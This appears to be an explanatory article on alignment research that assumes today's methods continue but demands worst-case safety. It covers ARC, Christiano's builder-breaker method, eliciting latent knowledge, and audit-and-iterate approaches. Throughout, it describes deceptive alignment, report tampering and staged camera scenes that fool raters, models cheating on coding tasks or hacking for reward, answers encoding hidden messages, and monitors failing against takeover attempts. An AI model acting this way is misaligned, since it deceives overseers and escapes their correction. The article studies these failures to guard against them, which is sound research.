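# Alignment research programs that assume today's AI methods will continue but demand worst-case safety

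## What do "prosaic" and "worst-case" mean as labels for alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This work is often called "prosaic" if the researchers assume that powerful AI will come from recognisable versions of today's machine learning. It is called "worst-case" if they demand a safety method that holds up in every plausible situation, and "average-case" if they accept one that works in typical situations. Some researchers make the prosaic assumption and also demand worst-case safety. The best-known group doing this is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021.

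### How developers train a network, and what can go wrong

Developers produce a neural network's behaviour by training it, not by writing instructions. The network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that chain that training can adjust. Developers start with random weights, feed in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, and score how wrong the network's guess was. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. For a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they then reward outputs that people prefer or that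 pass a program's check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, and penalise others.

A misaligned system works towards something other than what people wanted from it. Misalignment can arise because training acts on a score, and more than one kind of behaviour can score well. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI that runs a warehouse's logistics. Reports on its deliveries go back to a data centre and later become training data. The AI can raise its score by delivering on time or by tampering with the reports. Suppose it tampers once, and the developers notice and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The network could learn never to tamper with the reports, or it could learn never to let a record of tampering reach the data centre. Both lessons fit the correction equally well, so the data do not determine which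 one it learns.

Phrases such as "works towards" are shorthand. Christiano expects a real network to be fragmented, without a coherent set of beliefs and desires. He worries that its outputs will lead to a bad outcome more often than chance would explain.

Deceptive alignment is the form of misalignment that ordinary testing is least likely to catch. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects to gain by doing so, and would behave differently elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term with a toy case. Trainers want a robot to go to one corner of a grid, A, but it has acquired the aim of reaching another corner, B. It plays five rounds, and the trainers can adjust it only during the first two. If it goes to B in either of those rounds, they correct it, and it goes to A from then on.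 A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there once, while a robot that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. If the robot knows these rules and cares about its total visits to B across all five rounds, it does better by behaving well in training.

Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's aim must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the model must have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. Current models often recognise that someone is evaluating them, which partly meets the second condition. The first condition is harder to judge. Hubinger and colleagues found it unclear when training would encourage long-lasting aims, but thought tasks that require planning across episodes were most likely to do so.

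### One failure in a million

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and test inputs come from the same mix as real ones. The chance that ten thousand random tests all pass is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%. If people then use the model a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

Ten thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would bring 300,000 failures. A tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once.

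Testers can extrapolate from a small sample to some extent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query draws out a given bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to forecast bad behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. With ten thousand tests, a forecast could cover up to ten million uses, a hundredth of the billion in the example.

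Whether 1,000 failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. A thousand garbled translations in a billion would be an excellent record. Christiano thinks that when each individual decision has low stakes and the score measures the right thing, developers can keep retraining the system on its own mistakes and get a good outcome. When one decision can do irreparable harm, good average performance is not enough. He imagines a system that performs well except in one of every quadrillion decisions, when it tries to kill everyone.

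The arithmetic does not work for a deceptively aligned model, because it assumes that failures are scattered at random across the inputs. In the grid example, a tester who watches the two training rounds sees no failures, and the robot then fails in all three rounds that follow. More tests of the same sort would add nothing. In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) expects the worst misbehaviour to follow this pattern, occurring mainly where a model thinks nobody will detect it. He adds that it may be very rare.

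### Prosaic and foundational research

Christiano gave "prosaic" its present sense in 2016, using it for a possible future in which developers build AI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He sketched a large neural network, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained with some variant of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). Prosaic alignment is research aimed at that future. Its defining assumption, paradigm continuity, is that future systems will be large neural networks that developers train by gradient descent, much as they do now.

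The assumption that today's methods will continue allows for considerable change. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, appeared a year after Christiano's sketch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. The assumption still holds because developers still train large networks by gradient descent. It would no longer hold if engineers derived a system from a theory of rational choice and wrote it out as a readable program.

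"Prosaic" describes an assumption that today's methods will lead to advanced AI, not a research method, so a prosaic program can consist entirely of mathematics. Researchers can do this work without being confident in the assumption. In 2016 Christiano claimed only that it had a better than 10% chance of being true, and he considered that ample reason to prepare.

Foundational research does not assume that today's AI methods will continue. Some of its researchers, originally centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, believe that people do not yet understand what an agent is or how one should make decisions, and that safety work needs those answers early. Others look for a different way to build AI. In a review of Ngo's post, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy raised the possibility that deep learning is the wrong route and that a better one would begin from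 understanding. Christiano agrees that a safe design may eventually need foundational work, such as a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should think. But he would first try to design the safe algorithm, and work on the theory once that attempt had shown exactly which question needs an answer. He told AXRP that someone who studies "optimisation" in an open-ended way has no statement of what they are looking for, though he allowed that this is the right approach in some fields.

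### What the worst case ranges over

Under a worst-case standard, a proposal fails if it breaks in even one plausible situation. This standard means little until someone specifies which situations count, and alignment researchers use at least four different sets.

When the proposal is a training method, the critic tries to describe a misaligned network that gradient descent might produce under it. The network doesn't have to be likely, but it must be consistent with what is known about machine learning. Christiano described his own research as working through an inventory of such hard cases. In one of them, a network represents the world as atoms and has no native concept of a person. If asked whether people in a predicted future are happy, it can only predict what a human observer would report, and the observer would report the same thing if a cheerful scene were staged for the camera.

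This sort of worst case is a standard that researchers choose, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, warned against mistaking it for a forecast. Gradient descent does not deliberately pick dangerous models, so the actual risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. A researcher may still want a method that works for all of them. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, since a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening.

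"Worst-case" can refer to the inputs that a model might meet once its weights are fixed. The worst input may come up by accident or because an adversary chose it. Random use hits a one-in-a-million failure about once per million tries, but an attacker who finds the failure can trigger it at will. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model ignore its developers' instructions, are the familiar example. The adversary can also be the model itself. Shlegeris imagines an unaligned AI whose proposed actions are reviewed by ten clever humans, and expects it to find something harmful that they miss. The rarity of disastrous actions is then no reassurance, because the AI is searching for them.

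Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, judge an algorithm by its hardest possible input. For an algorithm that analyses neural networks, the input is a list of weights, so this standard covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that no training run would produce. One can choose weights by hand to build a network that checks whether its input satisfies a long set of logical constraints and fails exactly when the input satisfies them. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a network ever fails could also tell whether any set of constraints has a solution, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast algorithm can do that in every case.

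**Environments an agent might face.** A theorist of agents may study a rule for learning and acting without assuming any particular network, and ask how far the rule falls short of the best possible behaviour in the least favourable environment of some class. The class has to be limited, because no rule does well in every possible environment. For example, an agent might face two identical doors, one of which may destroy it. Any rule that opens a door fails in the environment where that door is the deadly one, and a rule that opens neither fails where everything of value is behind them.

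Let f(θ, x) equal 1 if a network with weights θ fails on input x, and 0 if it does not. An average-case claim about one network bounds the mean of f(θ, x) over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case claim over inputs requires f(θ, x) = 0 for every x. A worst-case claim over learned networks requires some property to hold for every θ that training might plausibly produce, and the complexity theorist's version requires it for every θ whatsoever. That property can itself be an average. For example, a program that requires a low mean failure rate on typical inputs from every network that training could produce is worst-case about networks and average-case about inputs.

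A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds. The term describes how strong the evidence is, while "worst-case" describes how much the claim covers. A proof that a model fails on at most one input in a million from a given distribution would be a formal guarantee of an average-case property, and a billion uses could still bring 1,000 failures. Researchers can also hold a proposal to a worst-case standard without proving anything, by looking for counterexamples for years and finding none, which is about as much as Christiano expected from a successful search. Ngo considers formal verification more principled than attacking a model to see what breaks, since the results of an attack depend on the attacker's skill. He adds that formally specifying or verifying any non-trivial safety property would take significant breakthroughs.

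Ngo also uses a category between average and worst, the pessimistic case, which assumes that things go badly but not as badly as possible. A tester might assume, for example, that a model deceives whenever it sees an opening, but not that it sees through every test. The boundaries on both sides are a matter of judgement. An argument by Shlegeris supports aiming for this middle ground. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as alignment research progresses relative to the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more research is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. By this argument, a researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than expected, but not on nearly hopeless ones.

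### Placing a program

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of research, with the pessimistic case lying between the two columns.

| | Average-case standard | Worst-case standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic** (assumes paradigm continuity) | Make networks like today's behave better on typical inputs and in typical training runs | Find a method for networks like today's that no plausible case breaks |
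| **Foundational** (does not assume it) | Find a theory of agents, or a new way to build AI, that works in typical conditions | Find a theory of agents, or a new way to build AI, that holds across a whole stated class of cases |

A program's place in the table depends on whether it relies on future AI resembling today's, and whether it rejects a proposal over one plausible counterexample or only over a bad typical result.

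The first question depends on whether a program relies on current methods continuing. A theorem about every possible learning system applies to current networks but would still apply if the paradigm changed, so a program built on such theorems is foundational even if its staff run their experiments on current models. The second question is easiest to answer from how researchers respond to a setback. Suppose a training method cuts a model's harmful answers from 5% to 0.1%, and then someone finds a phrase that draws out a harmful answer every time. Researchers with an average-case standard fix that failure and report the improvement, while those with a worst-case standard over inputs reject the method. Kosoy would drop the words "average" and "worst" because "average" doesn't specify a distribution. She calls a method "fragile" if it suits people who can tolerate failures and fix the system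 after each one, and "robust" if it suits people who cannot tolerate even one.

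## Why demand worst-case safety if today's methods are expected to scale?

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) explains why he did not want to rely on improving the average behaviour of today's models and carrying the improvements forward, even if today's methods lead to advanced AI. Most techniques for keeping a model honest depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and how both change as networks grow. A technique can work on this year's model because of a fact that no longer holds for a larger one.

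He therefore set out to find a training method that would work however those facts turned out. He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He would reject a method if anyone could tell a plausible story in which it led to this. He would also reject a method as uncompetitive if developers who used it would get much weaker or costlier systems than those who did not. Without that second condition the problem would be easy, since a developer can always decline to use a model it does not trust.

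### How a failure story rules out a method

The work alternates between proposing a method and looking for a story in which it fails. In one early proposal, which relied on human feedback, an AI predicts the video its cameras would record after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-rated one. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways that no rater can see and using it to feed the cameras a staged scene. A staged scene can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses one of those plans. Christiano thought this fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. The story contradicted nothing he knew, and that was enough reason for him to keep looking for another method.

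He next considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. This could fail if gradient descent found the AI's model of the world by comparing many possible models of physics against a large amount of video. The intermediate results would be too numerous to store in the network and would take too much computation to reproduce, so no assistant could explain to a person why they should trust a prediction about events off camera, such as what code a distant computer is running.

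A third proposal was to search only for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano objected with his story of a network that represents the world as atoms. That story was impossible as he first told it, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes itself. He then changed it to a network whose concepts are lower-level than human ones, or alien to them, and the objection held again. Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. If every proposal fails, he goes back over the stories in more detail. If a story contradicts something he knows about the world, he may add an explicit assumption that makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. If the stories hold up and he has no new proposal, he tries to combine them into an account of why alignment might be impossible.

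### Why he thought it could be done on paper

Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment method for which there is no plausible story of how it would fail. He admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that theoretical problems, unlike messy practical ones, tend to end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. Another was that modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and also work at scale, so an alignment method might do both.

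Christiano relied mainly on an intuition about the failure itself. In the comments he compared egregious misalignment to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now sends every keystroke to a stranger. He thought careful programmers should be able to rule that out without knowing much about how compression works. A commenter objected that an AI seeking power is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet write down a training scheme that avoids it. Christiano replied that insecure software is in a sense the default too, and that programmers can hope to completely exclude a failure so different from what they wanted. He did not extend this to engineering in general, and if asked for a bridge that stands in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible.

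A worst-case standard also makes research faster. It is easier to think of one way a method could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice, and a method meant to work everywhere must work in toy cases simple enough to reason about. Critics object that no real network will consist of a list of logical deductions. Christiano replies that capable networks will contain steps resembling deduction or physical modelling, and that he has seen no alignment method that works because a network is complicated. Experiments come later, to measure quantities that theory leaves open, such as whether a safe method might need 1% more resources than an unsafe one or a hundred times as many. He expected that there would eventually be orders of magnitude more applied work than theory.

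### Which reasons for worst-case thinking apply

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris separated six reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as they can, after noticing that he had been mixing up two of them. Christiano's reason is the one cryptographers use, that a solution to the hardest version of a problem also covers the easier ones. So if someone calls a failure story far-fetched, Christiano can agree and keep working on it unless the critic shows that such pessimism makes the problem insoluble.

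A second reason is that a capable misaligned model would actively search for flaws in its overseers' safeguards, so Shlegeris thinks that blocking only some of its routes past them achieves little. Gradient descent does not search for flaws in this way, so this reason justifies Christiano in assuming the worst about what a misaligned network would do, but not in assuming that training will produce one.

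Christiano's approach is meant to work whether or not most of the networks training could find are dangerous. If most of them were, a worst-case standard would be unnecessary, because the typical network would already fail.

The argument that effort does the most good where the odds are near even does little to support Christiano's demand for worst-case safety. It gives no reason to worry about the most far-fetched scenarios, and for someone who thinks disaster is likely, it favours working on scenarios that are better than they expect.

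Shlegeris's fifth reason is that many unlikely failures can add up. His example is a terrorist among the people labelling the training data, and he guesses there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. This is a reason to take unlikely scenarios seriously, though a hundred separate precautions would work as well against them as one worst-case algorithm. His last reason, that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, is a reason to lower every estimate, but not to prefer any particular standard.

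### The 2026 version of the argument

Christiano restated his case in *Returning to ARC* (2026), when he came back to the organisation as executive director. He thinks his 2016 description of a prosaic future fits 2026 well, and suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be smaller than those of the past ten years. He still guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before that point, meaning that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

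Christiano's main concern is that the methods would fail together. Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise in better ways, but all of that work fails if very capable models end up doing whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers arrange the details. Other researchers build monitors and restrictions to stop takeover attempts. These stop working when people cannot recognise a malicious act even after someone has pointed it out, and he thinks this would happen to many different safeguards at about the same time. Better detection of misalignment provides a warning, but that is of limited use if no remedy works. Developers could slow down, which he expects to gain months or years.

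He doubts that waiting to see how the methods fail would teach researchers much. A model that hacks an outside company to get its reward may differ only in capability from one that tries to take over a government. He also expects the time gained to be chaotic, with too few people to handle immediate threats and with AI systems still producing research that looks good in the short term. He would rather do some of the thinking beforehand.

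In 2026, Christiano called ARC's approach the best "backup plan if more prosaic methods break down". Here "more prosaic" means closer to ordinary practice. By his 2016 definition, ARC's own work is prosaic too, since it concerns large networks trained by gradient descent. His justification has also changed, from rejecting a method in 2021 if there was any plausible story of how it could fail to preparing in 2026 for a scenario to which he gives a substantial probability.

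He also gives what he considers one of the main arguments against working on ARC. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could in principle scale, but an AI might still take over because developers applied them badly. He thinks technical people should by default work on that risk, and that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research. One commenter thought he was giving existing methods too much credit, arguing that most of what developers call alignment is more reinforcement learning. The commenter added that developers had supervised frontier models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking other companies.

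### The case for iterating with imperfect safeguards

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues for the opposite approach for early systems with roughly human-expert abilities. Developers train a model and audit it with several largely independent methods, such as attacking it with hostile prompts or inspecting its internal representations. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind training to before the problem arose and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The essay hypothesizes that this loop will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that then passes is very likely to be aligned.

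The author grants that no single audit is reliable, but thinks half a dozen good ones would be enough. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal states, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many staged ones. The author knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that such thorough testing would clearly have missed. For example, evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found it cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

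However, Christiano wrote in 2026 that AI systems are already fully aware that developers are evaluating them. This meets only part of the essay's condition, since a model that always suspects it is being tested may never see an opportunity to misbehave. But this awareness makes a clean audit weaker evidence of safety.

The essay describes two limits. Each round of retraining favours models that pass the audits, whether or not they are aligned. With excellent and varied audits, developers might run thousands of rounds before this matters, but with two or three audits, a handful of rounds could be too many. The approach is also likely to start failing once systems reason much better than people do. The author hopes that human-level AI researchers will have found something better by then. Christiano doubts they will be good enough in time, and this is the main disagreement between the two plans.

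Using several safeguards adds less safety when they tend to fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares the extreme cases for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%. If there is a 25% chance that one shared cause defeats every safeguard, adding more cannot bring the risk below 25%.

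Dung and Mai then assessed seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, by argument rather than experiment. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels shared almost all their weaknesses, because all three adjust an already trained model through feedback. Some other pairs shared fewer weaknesses. Debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, largely complemented a technique that finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both could still fail if a model generalised from its alignment training in a dangerous way, which is the failure that worries Christiano most.

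### Alfour's objections

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, doubted that iteration would work even up to that point. In a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022, he argued that alignment is too abstract to break into parts that researchers can measure, and that laboratory results would stop applying in the outside world. For example, a model with internet access might keep notes online, where tools for inspecting its weights would not find them. Christiano replied that researchers can deliberately create such situations long before they are dangerous. He was confident of this for models that cheat to raise their scores, and put the chance above 50% for deceptive alignment, assuming that it turns out to be a problem at all.

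Alfour also imagined AI supervisors that can judge plans up to a day ahead, and a planning AI that then learns to plan years ahead. Christiano answered that developers could train the supervisor and the planner as parts of one network on the same data, so whatever extends the planner's foresight should also extend the supervisor's. In his own research, he studied the exception, where the planner uses knowledge that the supervisor's answers leave out.

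Christiano had less of an answer to Alfour's last objection, which was that AI systems would merge with their tools and surroundings into larger systems that pursue aims nobody chose. He broadly agreed that human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability do not help with this, but said that aligned AIs would be better placed than people to handle it when it became serious. The objection applies to the worst-case approach too, because a search for ways one network can go wrong may miss a failure of the larger system.

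### Is the bar too high?

No proposal had met the standard when Christiano described it. He later said he could always think of a way that even iterated amplification, a broad scheme in which people supervise AI with the help of AI assistants, might fail. But nobody has shown that the standard is impossible to meet. The usual argument for impossibility is that no learner does well in every environment, but researchers can often get a worst-case guarantee by asking for less. For example, no rule can predict every sequence of coin tosses, but some rules do almost as well on any sequence as the best forecaster in a fixed panel. Christiano similarly asks only that a model not deliberately turn against its developers.

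A harder problem is that the standard is vague. A method passes when nobody can think of a plausible failure, which may only mean that people have not thought hard enough. Christiano replied that the difference between having no failures and having none that people can think of would not matter until some method passed, and that researchers should then try to argue that no failure story can exist. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked why that field's record did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that a lay reader with some theoretical background could probably describe attacks that the security proof of almost any practical system leaves open. He thought security fails because people give it low priority, although theorists usually see the weaknesses.

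He expected even a failed search to be useful, because it would probably turn up simple cases in which misalignment seems unavoidable, and researchers could learn from those what any successful method has to overcome. But he also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights. In that case only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed at the same time.

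## How did the problem of eliciting latent knowledge apply a worst-case standard?

ARC first used Christiano's method in public in December 2021, on a single problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could get a model to report what it knows when no person can check the answer. They called this problem ELK, and they would accept a training method as a solution only if it worked no matter how training shaped the model's internal workings.

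### The vault and its cameras

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a high-security building that protects a diamond. Its defences are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the cameras would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate such videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

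As in Christiano's earlier story of the staged scene, some of those actions would only make the diamond look safe, by swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough search might find a way to fool those too. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on the owner's sensors always staying ahead of the owner's AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks inside the predictor for facts that the camera doesn't show. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber will put up a screen with a picture of one. Its calculations must reflect the screen in some way, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The paper gives no formal definition of knowledge, but it lists signs of it. One sign is that some feature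 of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking improves the network's predictions.

To get at that knowledge, developers would add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would use gradient descent to train the reporter to match people's answers about scenes that people fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that it kept answering truthfully when a stronger AI did something nobody could follow.

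### Why human-labelled answers cannot separate the two reporters

Training a reporter to answer questions about what a predictor knows could produce either of two very different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers from those. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If a robber uses a screen that hides the theft perfectly, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

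In the training scenes, people know what happened, so the truth and the human belief coincide. The direct translator, which reports the truth, therefore gives the same answers as the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Training looks for the reporter with the smallest total error against the answers people supplied. Both reporters match those answers on every training question, so their total error is the same, and adding more scenes of this kind would not separate them. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it would copy them while the direct translator would be penalised for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed perfect labels.

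Nobody knows which reporter gradient descent would find. A researcher with an average-case standard could train a few reporters and see which kind resulted. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the method fails before any experiment is run, because it could produce the human simulator.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues turned his alternation between proposals and failure stories into a game between a builder and a breaker. The breaker has to specify how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder then describes the reporter they hope training will find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder can try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would prefer the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs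 a new method.

The worst case covers the ways a predictor might reason and the reporters that training might then select. In the main test world, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. It infers probable values for the variables it can't observe from those it can. People in this world also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The three authors expected real predictors to be much messier, but thought it would be strange if a method worked on a messy predictor and failed on a tidy one.

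Under the rules, the breaker's bad reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a plain question about the physical world, even though the predictor has latent knowledge of the right one. Disputes about human values and borderline cases therefore do not count. The builder may use only a little more computation than training the same AI without a reporter would take.

### Proposals that improve the training data

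One way to separate the reporters is to find scenes that would mislead a human observer but for which someone has the right answer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the observers, and then label the scenes. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer hasn't thought of. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly.

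The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but it fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person understands.

The builder could next turn to AI assistants, as Christiano had, and have them teach people such facts. Even if the assistants were honest and worked as well as anyone could hope, gradient descent might still acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds that way. The builder could run out of computing power before people had learned everything the predictor uses, and a reporter that imitated these better-informed people would still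 miss some tampering.

If people could adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, they might find nothing in it that they recognise as a diamond. Christiano's story of a network that represents the world as atoms illustrates this problem. ARC calls the task of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones ontology identification. ARC thought a mismatch as neat as atoms was unlikely and worried most about a messy one, in which people would not recognise the network's internal categories as concepts at all.

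### Proposals that penalise the human simulator

The builder could not separate the reporters by their answers, but can try to separate them by how they work. Training would minimise the total error plus λ·C(R), where C(R) measures some undesirable property of the reporter and λ sets its weight. Both reporters have zero error, so training selects whichever has the smaller C. The builder needs a C that is smaller for the direct translator in every plausible world.

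Penalizing complexity could favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but only up to some size of predictor, beyond which the human simulator is simpler. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, and the size of that model stays fixed as AI improves. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary can grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fields, the translator must build up atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people present.

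The builder could penalise computing time instead. The human simulator must think through the whole scene as a person would, even to answer one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But lookup can also be slow, because in a predictor with ten trillion variables even a simple question might depend on a great many of them. Still, this counterexample left Christiano and colleagues with more hope than the earlier ones. If the training scenes required hard enough reasoning, the human simulator would need more computing time too, while the translator could reuse the predictor's work. Suitable scenes are difficult to find, however. An encrypted message, for instance, would be too hard for both reporters and give neither an advantage.

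Another penalty counts the reporter's own computation plus all the predictor's computation that it relies on. Suppose the predictor follows events through time and produces the video last. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and later the screen rips in full view. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator must wait to learn whether the video will reveal it, so it incurs a larger penalty.

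The breaker responds with a scenario in which a robber sets up perfect tampering first and will steal the diamond later only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is in place, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A bad reporter can look for proof that the diamond is safe or proof that people will think so, and stop when it finds either. It finishes sooner than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it.

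None of the proposals worked in every world, but the authors saw no sign that they were stuck, because several penalties dealt with the simplest version of the problem and nobody had found a single counterexample that captured a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The 2022 prize contest

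ARC then invited outsiders to act as builders. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for an entry that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and that ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had a counterexample to every prize-winning approach.

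Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, although the tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth. The direct translator's answers barely change. But the penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the penalty would fall on an honest reporter, whose answers would change abruptly.

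The approach with the most prize-winners rewarded a reporter for giving answers that help another AI with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful than a human's guess. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information in code. A scene has many details that no observer could know, and the reporter could choose its answers about them to encode a message unrelated to the answers' literal meaning.

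Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually more capable predictors. A simple predictor might be easy to translate honestly, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. The Alignment Research Center compared this to machine learning researchers' common hope that a system that learns honesty early will keep it. The scheme fails if a predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting, because an honest reporter would then need a new translation, and simulating a human could be easier.

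After the contest, ARC still had no penalty that favoured the direct translator in every plausible world, and no argument that such a penalty cannot exist. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a different approach to the same vault, checking whether a prediction arises for the usual reasons. By the time of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

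### Experiments with a weaker standard

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a more optimistic view, that reporters trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly and that the hard cases will never arise. Experiments can test how often reporters do this in existing models. But experimenters need to know the right answers to score a method, so they use facts that people can check and have words for, which leaves out the situation for which ARC designed the problem.

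Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained the probes only on easy questions in prompts with "Alice", and the main test used hard questions in prompts with "Bob".

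The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the hard questions, probes that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and probes given the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 in the main test, which closed 75% of the gap between those two scores. It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe could often find the right answer.

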